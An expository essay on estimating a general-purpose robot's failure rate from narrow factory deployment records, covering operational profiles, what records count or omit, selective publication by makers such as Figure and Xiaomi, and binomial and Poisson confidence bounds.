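# Estimating a General-Purpose Robot's Reliability from Records of Narrow Deployments

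## The question a narrow record is asked to answer

A general-purpose robot is one that its makers intend for many different tasks in many places, with the same body and largely the same learned control software. Most such robots now at work do much less. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes humanoid robots entering factories "one station and one repetitive task at a time". Their operating records therefore cover many hours but few tasks.

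Suppose a robot has loaded sheet metal at one station for months, and a log shows how many parts it loaded and how many it dropped or misplaced. The factory now wants to give it a different job. What can the factory infer from the log about how often the robot will fail at the new job? This question arises at BMW's plant in Spartanburg. A humanoid called Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 parts there, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Its successor is due to sort parts in logistics at the same plant.

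Reliability engineering, which estimates how often equipment fails in use, has a short formula for this problem. The formula uses a few terms.

### The terms

These robots usually run on a policy, which is learned software that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes policies as deep neural networks that developers train to imitate demonstrations. He distinguishes a policy's capability, which is what it has shown it can do, from its reliability in the varied conditions of real use. Nobody can tell from inspecting the network which situations it will handle, so much of the evidence about reliability has to come from counting successes and failures.

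The unit counted is the attempt, which is one try at one task cycle, such as picking up a panel, placing it in the fixture and letting go. Reliability engineers call this a demand. Attempts that someone breaks off halfway still count, and *Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping them in the record.

A failure is an attempt or event that breaks a stated requirement. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines software failure in much the same way, and counts a correct response after the deadline as a failure. The requirement needs to be stated every time because the same work can meet one requirement and break another. Xinhua reports that Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing robots, claims a 97 percent success rate in separating pieces of fabric and says that more than 98 percent of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. These rates measure different requirements,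 and the company gives both for a single product category and fabric type.

Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures, measured in attempts, hours or distance. A failure rate can therefore be a probability of failure per attempt or an expected number of failures per hour. Equal rates per attempt can mean different rates per hour if one worker is faster than another. On an automotive line that Xinhua describes, a worker took about 18 seconds per cycle and a robot as little as 12.9. If each failed once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure), the worker would fail about every 5 hours and the robot, at its fastest, about every 3.6. In the rest of this section, "failure rate" means the probability per attempt.

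Conditions are the features of an attempt that can affect failure, such as the task, the object, the lighting, the layout, people nearby and wear. The operational profile of a use is how often each set of conditions occurs in it. The idea comes from software engineering, where Musa and Ackerman defined the profile as a program's inputs together with their relative frequencies. They also required specifying the profile and which failures count before measuring reliability during system testing. Robotics has had a version of the idea since 2005, when *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu) extended the mean time to failure, a standard reliability figure, to include the effects of operating conditions.

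### A failure rate belongs to a use

Write c for one set of conditions and f(c) for the probability that the robot fails an attempt under those conditions. Let P be the source profile, the operational profile of the recorded deployment, so that P(c) is the share of recorded attempts that took place under c. The failure rate in that deployment is

R(P) = Σ P(c) × f(c), summed over all conditions c.

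Let Q be the target profile, that of the use one wants to predict. The same robot's failure rate there is

R(Q) = Σ Q(c) × f(c).

Every attempt takes place under exactly one set of conditions, so this is a weighted average and involves no statistical assumption yet. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the software version, in which each possible input either causes a failure or does not, and the failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs that cause failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) groups inputs into classes of similar difficulty and weights each class's failure probability by its share of use, which is closer to what one can do with a robot.

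In an example with invented numbers, the sheet-metal robot fails on 0.2% of attempts when the panel sits squarely in its rack and on 8% when the panel has shifted. At the recorded station, 98% of panels sit squarely, so the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 8%, or about 0.36%. At a second station, with older racks, only 40% sit squarely, so the rate is 0.40 × 0.2% + 0.60 × 8%, or about 4.9%. The failure rate is almost fourteen times as high at the second station, even though its robot is identical to the first and behaves the same way as the first in each condition.

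The effect also occurs with real test scores. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, about 59% would be correct (both figures are calculated from the two scores). Two testers can report different accuracies for the same reason, without either making a mistake. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportion Wiesbrock gives for Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

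The formula carries f(c) over from P to Q unchanged, which is safe only if c includes everything that matters. Much of the difficulty in using narrow records comes from this condition. For example, "the panel has shifted" covers a slip of one centimetre and a slip of ten. If slips at the second station are mostly large, the 8% measured at the first station is the wrong number to carry over, even though both logs would contain the same words. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) formally defines a task as an instruction, a rule for success and a probability distribution over starting states, so even a single task has a small operational profile inside it. Finer conditions make the carried-over probabilities more believable but leave fewer recorded attempts in each, and there is no general rule for how fine to make them.

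### What "general-purpose reliability" could mean

With f(c) fixed, changing the profile can move the failure rate anywhere between the smallest and largest f(c), which is 0.2% to 8% in the invented example. For a machine that only loads panels at one station, everyone knows roughly which profile a quoted rate refers to. A general-purpose robot is sold as a machine whose work the buyer chooses, so its reliability has no single value until someone names a target profile.

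A profile must include frequencies, which are missing from a list of tasks the robot can do and from a list of its known weaknesses. Zhao illustrates how much frequencies matter with an old study of IBM software, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. By his simple calculation, removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

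There are at least three ways to fill in the missing profile: average over a catalogue of tasks, take the worst task in the catalogue, or use one buyer's own mix of work. Each uses the same formula with different weights. The table applies them to a robot with four tasks. Its numbers are invented, except for the rate for loading sheet metal, which is the 0.36% from the example above, rounded.

| Task | Failure probability per attempt | Weight in catalogue average | Weight in worst task | Weight for a warehouse | Weight for an assembly shop |
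|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading sheet metal | 0.4% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Sorting parts into order | 3% | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Moving boxes | 1% | 25% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Plugging in cables | 20% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| **Resulting failure rate** | | **6.1%** | **20%** | **2.4%** | **5.4%** |

Research benchmarks mostly use the catalogue average, which is easy to compute and good for comparing two policies on equal terms. But whoever compiles the catalogue chooses the weights, and these need not match the mix of tasks in any factory. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, groups them under five capabilities and averages over the capabilities, so that a capability with many tasks does not dominate the total. Its 12 generalisation tasks therefore carry 20% of the overall score, whereas they would carry 29% in a plain average over tasks (calculated from the task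 counts). Both weightings are reasonable for a benchmark, but neither is an estimate of how often anyone will need the robot to generalise.

A catalogue average can overstate or understate a robot's reliability. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that narrow evaluations can hide critical failure modes and inflate reported performance. Musa and Ackerman describe the opposite error: testers who avoid repeating easy cases will see more failures than users do. In their example project, the failure rate expected in operation was half the rate in testing. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark paper, concludes that policies meant to generalise cannot be evaluated only by their aggregate success over a small set of fixed tasks.

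Taking the worst task has the advantage that nobody needs to know the mix. If the catalogue covers every condition the robot will meet, no profile can produce a failure rate above the worst f(c). Someone who fears a single bad failure more than a poor average may want that guarantee. But the figure depends heavily on what is in the catalogue. Adding one task that the robot cannot do at all raises the worst-task failure rate to 100%, though buyers may never ask for that task. A manufacturer that had to publish the figure would therefore have an incentive to leave hard tasks out. Describing conditions more finely also raises the figure or leaves it unchanged, because the failure rate for the worst task in its worst lighting is at least as high as that task's average. And only the attempts at that one task bear on the estimate, however large the rest of the record is.

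For language models, Zhao argues for using the buyer's own mix of tasks as the profile. Reliability is then how often a specified population of users will meet a specified failure, over a stated amount of use, for a fixed version of the system. Only this figure predicts the failures that somebody will see. The warehouse never plugs in a cable, so it should ignore the 6.1% in the table. But a figure based on one buyer's mix is of little use to the next buyer, and somebody has to find out the mix, often before the robot has arrived.

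That mix is itself uncertain. Tunctürk and colleagues give each class of work a range of possible shares, which narrows as the usage log grows, and carry the remaining uncertainty into the final estimate. For the assembly shop in the table, suppose cable work makes up anywhere from 10% to 30% of the total, with the rest split evenly between the two other jobs. The predicted failure rate then runs from 3.5% to 7.2%, even though every f(c) is known exactly. A catalogue average would avoid this uncertainty only because it doesn't estimate the failure rate for the buyer's own work. The buyer's mix is therefore the right default when deciding whether to put a robot to work, with the failure rate on the worst task as a second figure where one failure could do serious harm.

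### The gaps between the record and the claim

Even after someone has named Q, the recorded rate can be a poor prediction for three reasons: there are too few observations, the robot has changed, or the conditions have changed. People easily confuse these problems because each can be described as "we need more data", but each requires different data.

The familiar problem is having too few observations. The proportion of failures in the log differs by chance from the true failure rate, R(P). Confidence bounds address this by setting a limit on how far the true rate is likely to exceed the observed one.

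A robot has changed, in this sense, if f(c) has changed, whether because of a new gripper, a retrained policy or wear. Musa and Ackerman use a constant failure rate, their simplest model, only when both the software and its profile stay the same. For software under repair, they use models in which the rate falls as developers correct faults. If engineers updated the policy every few weeks during a deployment, the record covers several robots, and the last may have only a few weeks of history.

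When conditions change, Q differs from P. If the target use has a different mix of conditions already in the log, reweighting the log can help. If it has conditions the robot never met, the formula includes values of f(c) for which the record has no observations. Roboticists call such changes distribution shift, a term that also covers a robot behaving differently under conditions that look the same.

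Simple algebra keeps the gaps apart. Write r for the failure proportion in the log, R_old for the failure rate of the robot that produced the log, and R_new for that of the robot that will do the next job. Then

R_new(Q) − r = [R_old(P) − r] + [R_new(P) − R_old(P)] + [R_new(Q) − R_new(P)].

The brackets hold, from left to right, the error from too few observations, the effect of the changed robot and the effect of the changed conditions. (One could also change the conditions before the robot. The total would be the same, but the last two brackets would divide it differently.)

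In the two-station example, again with invented numbers, the log shows 30 failures in 10,000 attempts, so r is 0.30%, while the true rate at the old station is 0.36%. A new model of the robot cuts the failure rate on shifted panels from 8% to 4%. It is deployed at the station with the older racks, where it fails in about 2.5% of attempts. That is roughly 2.2 percentage points above the recorded rate. Sampling error adds 0.06 points to the difference, the better robot subtracts 0.08, and the changed conditions add 2.2. The new robot's failure rate is about eight times the rate in the log, even though it is better than the old one in one condition and no worse in the other.

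Both the robot and the conditions are changing at Spartanburg. Figure 02, which loaded sheet metal in the body shop, has been retired. AI Magazine's *BMW* quotes a BMW vice president who expects its successor, Figure 03, to take on "a sequencing use case in logistics". More hours of operation by Figure 02 would not have changed the size of the last two brackets.

More hours of the same work shrink only the first bracket. Zhao makes the same point about software, where more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile. The first bracket also shrinks unevenly across conditions, because a station supplies observations of each condition in proportion to P(c). In the invented example, 10,000 further attempts would add about 9,800 with square panels and 200 with shifted ones, although shifted panels cause nearly all the failures at the second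 station. They would add none for a condition that never occurs at the old station.

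## What deployment records count and leave out

The comparison of old and new robots above started from r, the share of recorded attempts that failed. To calculate r, we need the number of attempts and the number of failures, both counted against the same requirement. Companies that put humanoid robots into factories tend to publish the number of attempts, or something close to it, but not the number of failures.

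### What companies have published

Figure AI's account of Figure 02 at BMW is more detailed than most. In each cycle, the robot had to place three sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, all three parts correctly loaded in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human pausing or resetting the robot during a shift. The company reports the 90,000 parts and more than 1,250 hours of running, but not the robot's results against any of these targets. Its only details on hardware failures are that they were "minimal" and that the forearm failed most often.

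At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is about 30,000 cycles. A robot that just met the target by failing in 1% of them would have failed about 300 times, and one that failed a tenth as often would have failed about 30 times (both calculated from Figure's totals). The published figures are consistent with either robot, and also with one that missed the target.

Figure describes both an 11-month deployment and six months of daily running. Six months describes the exposure better, because 1,250 hours take 25 weeks at 10 hours a day and five days a week, assuming that one robot worked at a time. At the target pace, 30,000 cycles would take 700 hours, but the robot ran for 1,250, or about 150 seconds per cycle. It may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, working slowly or recovering from mistakes. Only some of these would be evidence against the robot's reliability: recovering from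 mistakes would be, but waiting would not, and the totals don't separate them.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, handle material in a workshop at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings. After a year they had run for about 1,000 hours and completed more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. The article also mentions 15 robots at 15 workstations. Here too, it is unclear whether the 1,000 hours are for each robot or for all of them together.

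A loading cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, so loading 60,000 parts takes roughly 580 to 670 hours. If the fleet ran for 1,000 hours in total, its robots spent about 60% of that time loading. If each of 15 robots ran for 1,000 hours and they loaded the 60,000 parts between them, they spent only about 4% of their time loading, which is hard to believe of a production workshop. A fleet total is more plausible, and averages about 67 hours and 4,000 parts per robot. Both figures could still describe a single robot, though the article's wording suggests they describe the fleet. This matters because 67 hours on each of 15 robots is little evidence about wear, while 1,000 hours on one robot is little evidence about how much robots and stations differ.

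Other records are much shorter. Chip.pl (2026), a Polish technology site, reports that Xiaomi's humanoid worked for three hours in March 2026 at a station that supplies nuts for electric-car production, and succeeded 90.2% of the time. In July Xiaomi claimed 98% for the same job, compared with about 99% for people. It also claimed 90% for each of two new jobs, sorting side panels for centre consoles and folding and putting away empty transport containers. Chip.pl notes that outsiders don't know how Xiaomi counted attempts, how often people intervened, how long errors took to fix or how often the robot needed servicing. According to the same article, the Chinese company AgiBot claims that its G2 robots had a 99.99% success rate over 64,828 operations during a multi-day broadcast from tablet production.

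In May 2026, Figure broadcast its own test of its newer robot, Figure 03, at the company's headquarters in San Jose. The robot had to find the barcode on each package and place the package on a conveyor with the barcode facing down. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three robots, taking turns, processed 249,560 packages in 200 hours. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there had been no failures, although the robots sometimes dropped a package or placed one wrongly. An investor quoted in Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* said that the conveyor was a large loop and that the same packages kept coming round. The number of different packages was therefore far below 249,560.

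Humanoid Guide also reports a reply from Jonathan Hurst, cofounder of Agility Robotics: "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He was referring to Agility's robot Digit, which the company has deployed with customers including Amazon, Schaeffler and GXO. Work at customers' sites would be better evidence than a run in the maker's own building, but Hurst's reply didn't include a count of attempts or failures.

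The table lists the published results and the number of failures they would imply. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the companies' percentages are accurate.

| Record | Published exposure | Published result | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | 90,000+ parts, 1,250+ hours | Targets only | Unknown |
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | 60,000+ parts, about 1,000 hours | Above 98% success | Fewer than about 1,200 |
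| Xiaomi, nuts, March 2026 | 3 hours | 90.2% success | About 14, at one attempt per 76-second line cycle |
| Xiaomi, nuts, July 2026 | None in Chip.pl's report | 98% success | Unknown |
| AgiBot G2 | 64,828 operations | 99.99% success | About 3 to 10, depending on rounding |
| Figure 03 livestream | 249,560 packages, 200 hours | "No failures" | No breakdowns; misplaced packages uncounted |

### What counts as a failure

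Adcock's claim of no failures is credible if "failure" means a hardware breakdown, as heise online presents it, but wrong if it means a package placed with its barcode facing the wrong way. If the robots misplaced one package in 500 (an invented figure), the same 200 hours would contain no failures under the first definition and about 500 under the second.

Missed placements matter most to a factory that is buying finished work, but their rate depends on whether parts or cycles are counted. Figure's target at BMW counted a cycle as correct only if all three parts were in place. A robot that misplaced one part in 300, and never two in the same cycle, would get 99.67% of parts right but only 99% of cycles. If two robots both performed this way, comparing one's rate per part with the other's rate per cycle would make the first look more reliable.

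The number of interventions measures how much human attention the robot needs. A cautious operator may pause a robot that was about to place a part correctly, which counts as an intervention without a missed placement. A robot can also misplace parts all day without an intervention if nobody stops it. Hardware faults differ from both because they may be rare per attempt and still take days to repair. Figure used its experience with the forearm to redesign the wrist electronics for Figure 03, so the old fault rate would be a poor guide to the new robot even if Figure published it.

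Safety events need a separate count because an attempt can succeed and still be dangerous. A robot might seat a panel correctly while swinging its elbow through a space where someone usually stands. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety research on robot manipulation, warn that unsafe behaviour can persist even when a robot nominally completes its task. They accept reliability results as evidence of safety only where researchers have explicitly tied them to reducing hazards, avoiding unsafe states or keeping failures from spreading. Success rates also leave out the severity of failures, which can range from a dropped bolt to a crushed hand.

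A record is easier to use if it counts each of these kinds of event separately, because each reader can then choose the requirement that fits the intended use. If the record gives only a combined total, nobody can separate the events afterwards.

### Help that keeps failures out of the count

The simplest way for a failure to go unrecorded is for the robot to retry and succeed. Xiaomi's robot has force sensors, and if a console panel jams, it can change position and try again. A factory that cares only about finished panels may rightly count the result as a success, but a station that allows half the time per panel may leave no room for a second try. If the log gives only the final outcome, its reader cannot tell how many successes needed a retry.

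Automatic recovery works similarly at a larger scale. Adcock said that a Figure 03 robot that gets stuck resets itself, and that one with a hardware or software problem can walk off for maintenance while another takes over. Neither event needs a human, so neither counts as an intervention. The conveyor keeps moving because spare robots are waiting on chargers, but the same fault would stop work for a customer who bought only one robot.

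Remote operators can hide failures more thoroughly. If someone takes control for two seconds to straighten a grasp, the attempt still succeeds, and the correction might not count as an intervention under Figure's definition at BMW, which requires a human to have to pause or reset the robot. Remote control was also the usual worry about the May livestream. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* describes viewers who suspected it after one robot appeared to touch its head, as if adjusting a headset. The reporter did not believe it, and Adcock said the robots were fully autonomous. Video can't show whether they were, but a log of every command sent to the robot from outside could.

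People nearby also help without touching the robot. They may straighten a rack, remove a bent part before the robot reaches it, or send difficult items to another station. Whoever keeps the log may not record this help because they regard it as ordinary housekeeping. If nobody does this work at the next site, the robot will face problems that staff at the first site had been removing.

Protective barriers have a similar effect on records of safety events. techAU's *Figure's fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* notes that traditional industrial robots almost always work behind steel fencing or light curtains, which are beams that detect a person crossing them. A robot behind such a barrier will have a record free of collisions with people, mostly because of the barrier. For the R(Q) formula, that record provides no observations of f(c) for any condition in which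 a person is within reach. techAU also describes an employee stepping within reach of a working robot during the livestream to attach a name tag. The encounter was safe, but it was only one, and the employee knew what to expect.

### Attempts, hours and unfinished runs

The choice of denominator can change a failure rate as much as the choice of which failures to count. AgiBot's 64,828 operations contributed to 17,625 tablets, or about 3.7 operations per tablet. AgiBot's claimed success rate of 99.99% implies about six failed operations. If each spoiled a different tablet, the failure rate would be 0.01% per operation but nearly 0.04% per tablet, which is the figure a tablet buyer would want.

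Reported hours are ambiguous because they can describe a station, a fleet or a single robot. The 200 hours in Figure's livestream are the station's operating time. heise online counts three robots in the rotation and techAU names four, so each worked for about 50 to 67 hours if they shared the time equally. A battery lasted about four hours, and then another robot took over. The run therefore tested many handovers, which is valuable, but it did not test any single robot for 200 hours.

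Some attempts also lack a known outcome. A shift may end with a part still in the gripper, or a time limit may expire while the robot is trying again. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning they know only that the event had not happened by a certain time. Figure's livestream is a censored observation of time to breakdown. OODA Loop reported that the stream would continue until a robot physically broke down, but it ended after 200 hours without a breakdown. If Adcock's account is right, the time to the first breakdown at that station was longer than 200 hours. Using 200 hours as the robots' lifetime would therefore underestimate it, though the run doesn't prove that they don't break down.

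Censoring is especially misleading when people end runs because something looks wrong. An operator who stops a robot just before it drops a panel has prevented a failure, and may then delete the attempt as incomplete. If the log omits attempts that were going badly, the success rate among the rest will be too high, no matter how many attempts remain.

### PhAIL: recording how long success takes

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) offers a way to record slow, failed and unfinished attempts separately. It is a laboratory benchmark, but its record-keeping would suit a factory log. A robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. A scheduler randomly picks which of four policies runs next. The operator does not know which policy is running and may intervene only with a safety stop.

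Each run contains many placements, and each placement gets a time T:

- If the robot places the item, T is the time since the previous placement, or since the start of the run.
- If the item ends up somewhere the robot does not recover it from, or a safety stop ends the placement, T is infinite.
- If time runs out while the robot is still trying, T is censored. It is longer than the time already spent, and otherwise unknown.

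Arkhangelskiy uses these times to estimate F(t), the probability that the robot has placed an item by time t. The curve levels off below 100%, and the gap is the share of placements that fail permanently. He uses Kaplan–Meier, a standard method for censored times. Whenever a placement succeeds, the method multiplies the share of placements still unfinished by the fraction of those under observation that did not succeed at that moment.

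In an example with invented numbers, a robot begins ten placements. Five succeed at 10 seconds, two run out of time at 20 seconds, two succeed at 30 seconds and one item falls on the floor. At 10 seconds the unfinished share drops to one half. At 30 seconds two of the three placements that remain under observation succeed, so the unfinished share falls to 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%, which is the estimated rate of unrecoverable failure. Counting the two timeouts as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 12.5%.

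The 17% depends on assuming that the two unfinished placements would have gone like the three that continued past 20 seconds. That is doubtful for a robot that keeps closing its gripper beside the item. Such a robot never does anything irreversible, so the method classifies it as slow. A factory that adopted PhAIL's curve should publish the number of timeouts next to it.

The curve lets readers apply their own time limit. Within 30 seconds, the policy GR00T N1.6 placed 51% of items, ahead of π0.5 with 47% and ACT with 44%. π0.5 was slightly ahead of GR00T on average time relative to a human operating the same arm remotely, and ACT was the most likely to beat the human's time. ACT was more often quick but did worse over the whole time allowed. Someone running a line that moves on after a few seconds might reasonably choose a different policy from someone whose line can wait, whereas a single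 success rate would give both the same ranking.

PhAIL's published intervention rates count only safety stops, which ended 2.0% of ACT's runs and 18.6% of those by SmolVLA, the weakest policy. Arkhangelskiy labels the rates a lower bound because they leave out items dropped outside the workspace. He also notes that very different mixtures of drops, safety stops and timeouts can produce the same final height of the curve, so the causes need to be recorded as well.

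### Habilis-β: counting interventions over an hour

PhAIL starts each run afresh, but a factory robot has to start each cycle with the scene as the last one left it. Tommoro Robotics's *Habilis-β* (2026) describes policies that did well in single trials but deteriorated quickly when repeating the task. The company therefore has a robot repeat a task in one continuous run, usually an hour long, without anyone resetting the scene after a success. If the robot does not finish a cycle within a time limit, or an operator has to stop it, the operator records an intervention, resets the scene and lets the run continue. The mean time between interventions is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions. The researchers report it alongside completed tasks per hour.

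In the real-world test, a humanoid took one object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor. Tommoro's own policy, Habilis-β, averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions, compared with 46.1 seconds for π0.5, the comparison policy. These averages imply about 26 interventions in the hour for Habilis-β and about 78 for π0.5.

Tommoro was testing its own model, and its headline comparison is the more flattering of two. The π0.5 in that comparison had learned from conventional demonstrations, each ending after one success. Tommoro also trained π0.5 on the kinds of data it used for Habilis-β, which included unstructured play and many cycles recorded without a reset. This version reached 94.6 seconds, so changing the training data closed more than half of the 91-second gap.

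Mean time between interventions also depends on the time limit, which is how long the protocol lets a robot fail before somebody steps in. In simulation, a version of GR00T succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts but averaged 20.4 seconds between interventions. The three simulated tasks had limits of 15, 15 and 30 seconds, which average 20. A robot that stood still would have scored about the same, and longer limits would have raised its score. Readers therefore need to know the time limit to interpret the measure.

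Speed affects this measure too, as it did for the worker and the robot on the automotive line. When Tommoro sped up Habilis-β's movements in simulation, its success rate rose from 76.8% to 78.5% and its output more than doubled, but the time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. Interventions per hour are the more relevant measure for a factory that pays someone to watch the robot, while failures per attempt are more relevant if it pays for spoiled goods.

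The protocol still allows staff to help the robot. They shuffle the objects in the bins after five interventions in a row, and they refill a nearly empty bin after three consecutive failures. Both rules are reasonable, and Tommoro discloses them. But they shorten the worst runs of failures, and they help a policy that fails often more than one that rarely fails.

### Which records become public

Figure, Xiaomi and AgiBot all published data about their own robots, and each had a reason to prefer good results. The data may still be accurate, but that incentive affects which periods and sites the public hears about.

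A reliability figure can depend on when counting starts. When the Kuavo robots arrived at ZhaoFeng, they could not hold parts steadily, and engineers put them through about 15,000 training grasps while adjusting grip force and software. If the reported 98% covers only the time after this tuning, it fairly describes a tuned robot but not the untuned one that a factory with a new kind of part would start with.

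The end date can also depend on the results. Figure had planned an eight-hour stream. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes Adcock's reason for extending it: "After zero failures yesterday, we decided to keep going." A stream that began with a breakdown would probably have stayed short and attracted less attention, so long public runs are more likely to be the ones that went well.

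The livestream was better protected against selection than the other records in one respect. The Bulgarian site Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* reports that Adcock promised it publicly about a day in advance, after an investor asked for proof that humanoids could last a full shift. After that, Figure could not quietly discard a bad result. But Adcock also said that the company's robots were already doing this every day, which implies many shifts whose results nobody outside the company has seen. Some observers also noted that Figure had shown the same task in a video almost a year earlier, so the public test used a job the company had practised.

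Unreported sites may distort reliability estimates most. Suppose 20 factories each try a robot for 200 attempts, and its true failure rate is 2% at every factory. The chance that at least one factory sees no more than one failure is about 85%. The maker could then truthfully publish a success rate of 99.5% or better from that factory and omit the other 19. A confidence bound computed from the published results alone would not correct for this omission. Disclosing how many sites tried the robot would help a great deal, even without their results.

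### The least a record must contain

To support an estimate for the same robot doing the same job, a record needs at least the following:

- The requirement that defines a failure, and what counts as one attempt.
- The number of attempts begun in a stated period, divided into successes, failures and unknown outcomes.
- Every intervention, on site or remote, with retries, automatic resets and robot swaps listed separately.
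- The reasons for starting and ending the record when it did, and the number of other sites or runs left out.
- The hours and attempts of each robot, with the dates of any change to its hardware or policy.

Applying the estimate to another job also requires the conditions of each attempt, or at least its task, object and station. Small details may need to be recorded too. When Arkhangelskiy swapped the sides where a camera and a bin stood, GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points.

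None of the published factory records above contains everything on the list. Much of the missing information probably exists, since Figure AI refers to "every intervention logged" on BMW's line. A factory considering the robot can ask for that log before signing a contract.

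## Estimating the failure rate where the robot has worked

Even a complete log has sampling error, which is the gap between the recorded proportion of failures, r, and the true rate, R(P). Two standard models, one for attempts and one for hours, show how large this gap could be. Both assume that failures are independent and that the failure rate is constant. For factory robots, these assumptions are usually a bigger problem than the arithmetic.

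### Counting attempts

Suppose the robot fails each attempt with the same probability p, and no outcome affects another. The number of failures in n attempts then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The natural estimate of p is k/n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a robot would have k or fewer failures only 5% of the time. At any higher failure rate, a result this good would be even less likely. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound.

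With no failures in n attempts, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no failures, the bound is about 1%, because a robot that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 attempts without a failure about 4.9% of the time.

Robotics research often uses far fewer attempts. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and reported no confidence intervals. A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials has an upper bound of 13.9% on its failure rate, so a perfect score is compatible with failing about one attempt in seven.

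The 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises quickly when failures occur. Dividing the middle column of this table by the number of attempts gives the bound, as long as failures are a small share of attempts.

| Failures observed | Divide by attempts (or hours) for the bound | Bound compared with the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.1 times |
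| 5 | 10.51 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.7 times |
| 30 | 40.69 | 1.4 times |

If AgiBot's 64,828 operations included six failures, the bound is about 0.018% per operation, twice the observed rate. In the invented two-station example, 30 failures in 10,000 attempts give a bound of 0.41%. This is above the true rate of 0.36% at the recorded station but only a twelfth of the 4.9% rate at the station with older racks, because the bound applies only to R(P).

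### Counting hours

Breakdowns and safety events can happen at any moment, so it is more natural to count them per hour. If they occur independently at a constant rate λ, their number in T hours follows the Poisson distribution, with an average of λT. The 95% upper bound on λ is

χ²(2k + 2) / 2T,

where k is the number of events and χ²(2k + 2) is the value that a chi-square variable with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom stays below 95% of the time. The table already contains half of each chi-square value, so the same numbers work for hours.

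Suppose that Figure 02 had no serious safety events in its 1,250 hours at BMW. The bound would be 3/1,250, or 0.0024 per hour, which is one event in 417 hours. For a robot working 50 hours a week, that is about one serious event every eight weeks. No factory would accept that rate, but 1,250 hours without an event cannot rule it out. To support a claim of one event in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 100 robots on the same schedule would need about 300,000 event-free hours, or 60 weeks of work.

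Each further hour without a failure also lowers the upper bound by less than the previous hour did. *How Much Testing is Needed to Manage Supportability Risks for Beyond-LEO Missions?* (Owens and de Weck, 2019) uses these bounds to plan spare parts for space missions. In its example, a second year without failures halves the upper bound, but a third year lowers the new bound by only one-third.

The required time also depends on the level of confidence. Owens and de Weck calculate that a part must run for 16,094 hours without a failure before we can be 80% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours. For 95% confidence, the same formula gives about 30,000 hours. A company can therefore make a record look nearly twice as strong by quoting the bound at 80% instead of 95%.

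Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that, after a record with no failures, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but that probability would also depend on what one believed before seeing the data.

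### Three hours of nuts and a year of bearings

Xiaomi's three-hour trial in March, with 90.2% success, is small enough for chance to matter a great deal. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the robots met the line's 76-second cycle time. At one attempt per cycle, three hours is about 142 attempts, of which about 14 failed. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 84% to 94.5%. (This interval has two sides, with 2.5% left out at each end. The bounds above leave out 5% at one end.)

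The number of attempts is an assumption. According to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*, two robots worked the shift and completed about 90% of the work assigned to them, which included moving materials. If each robot had made 142 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%. The 90% figure also may not be a success rate per attempt, since it is a share of assigned work.

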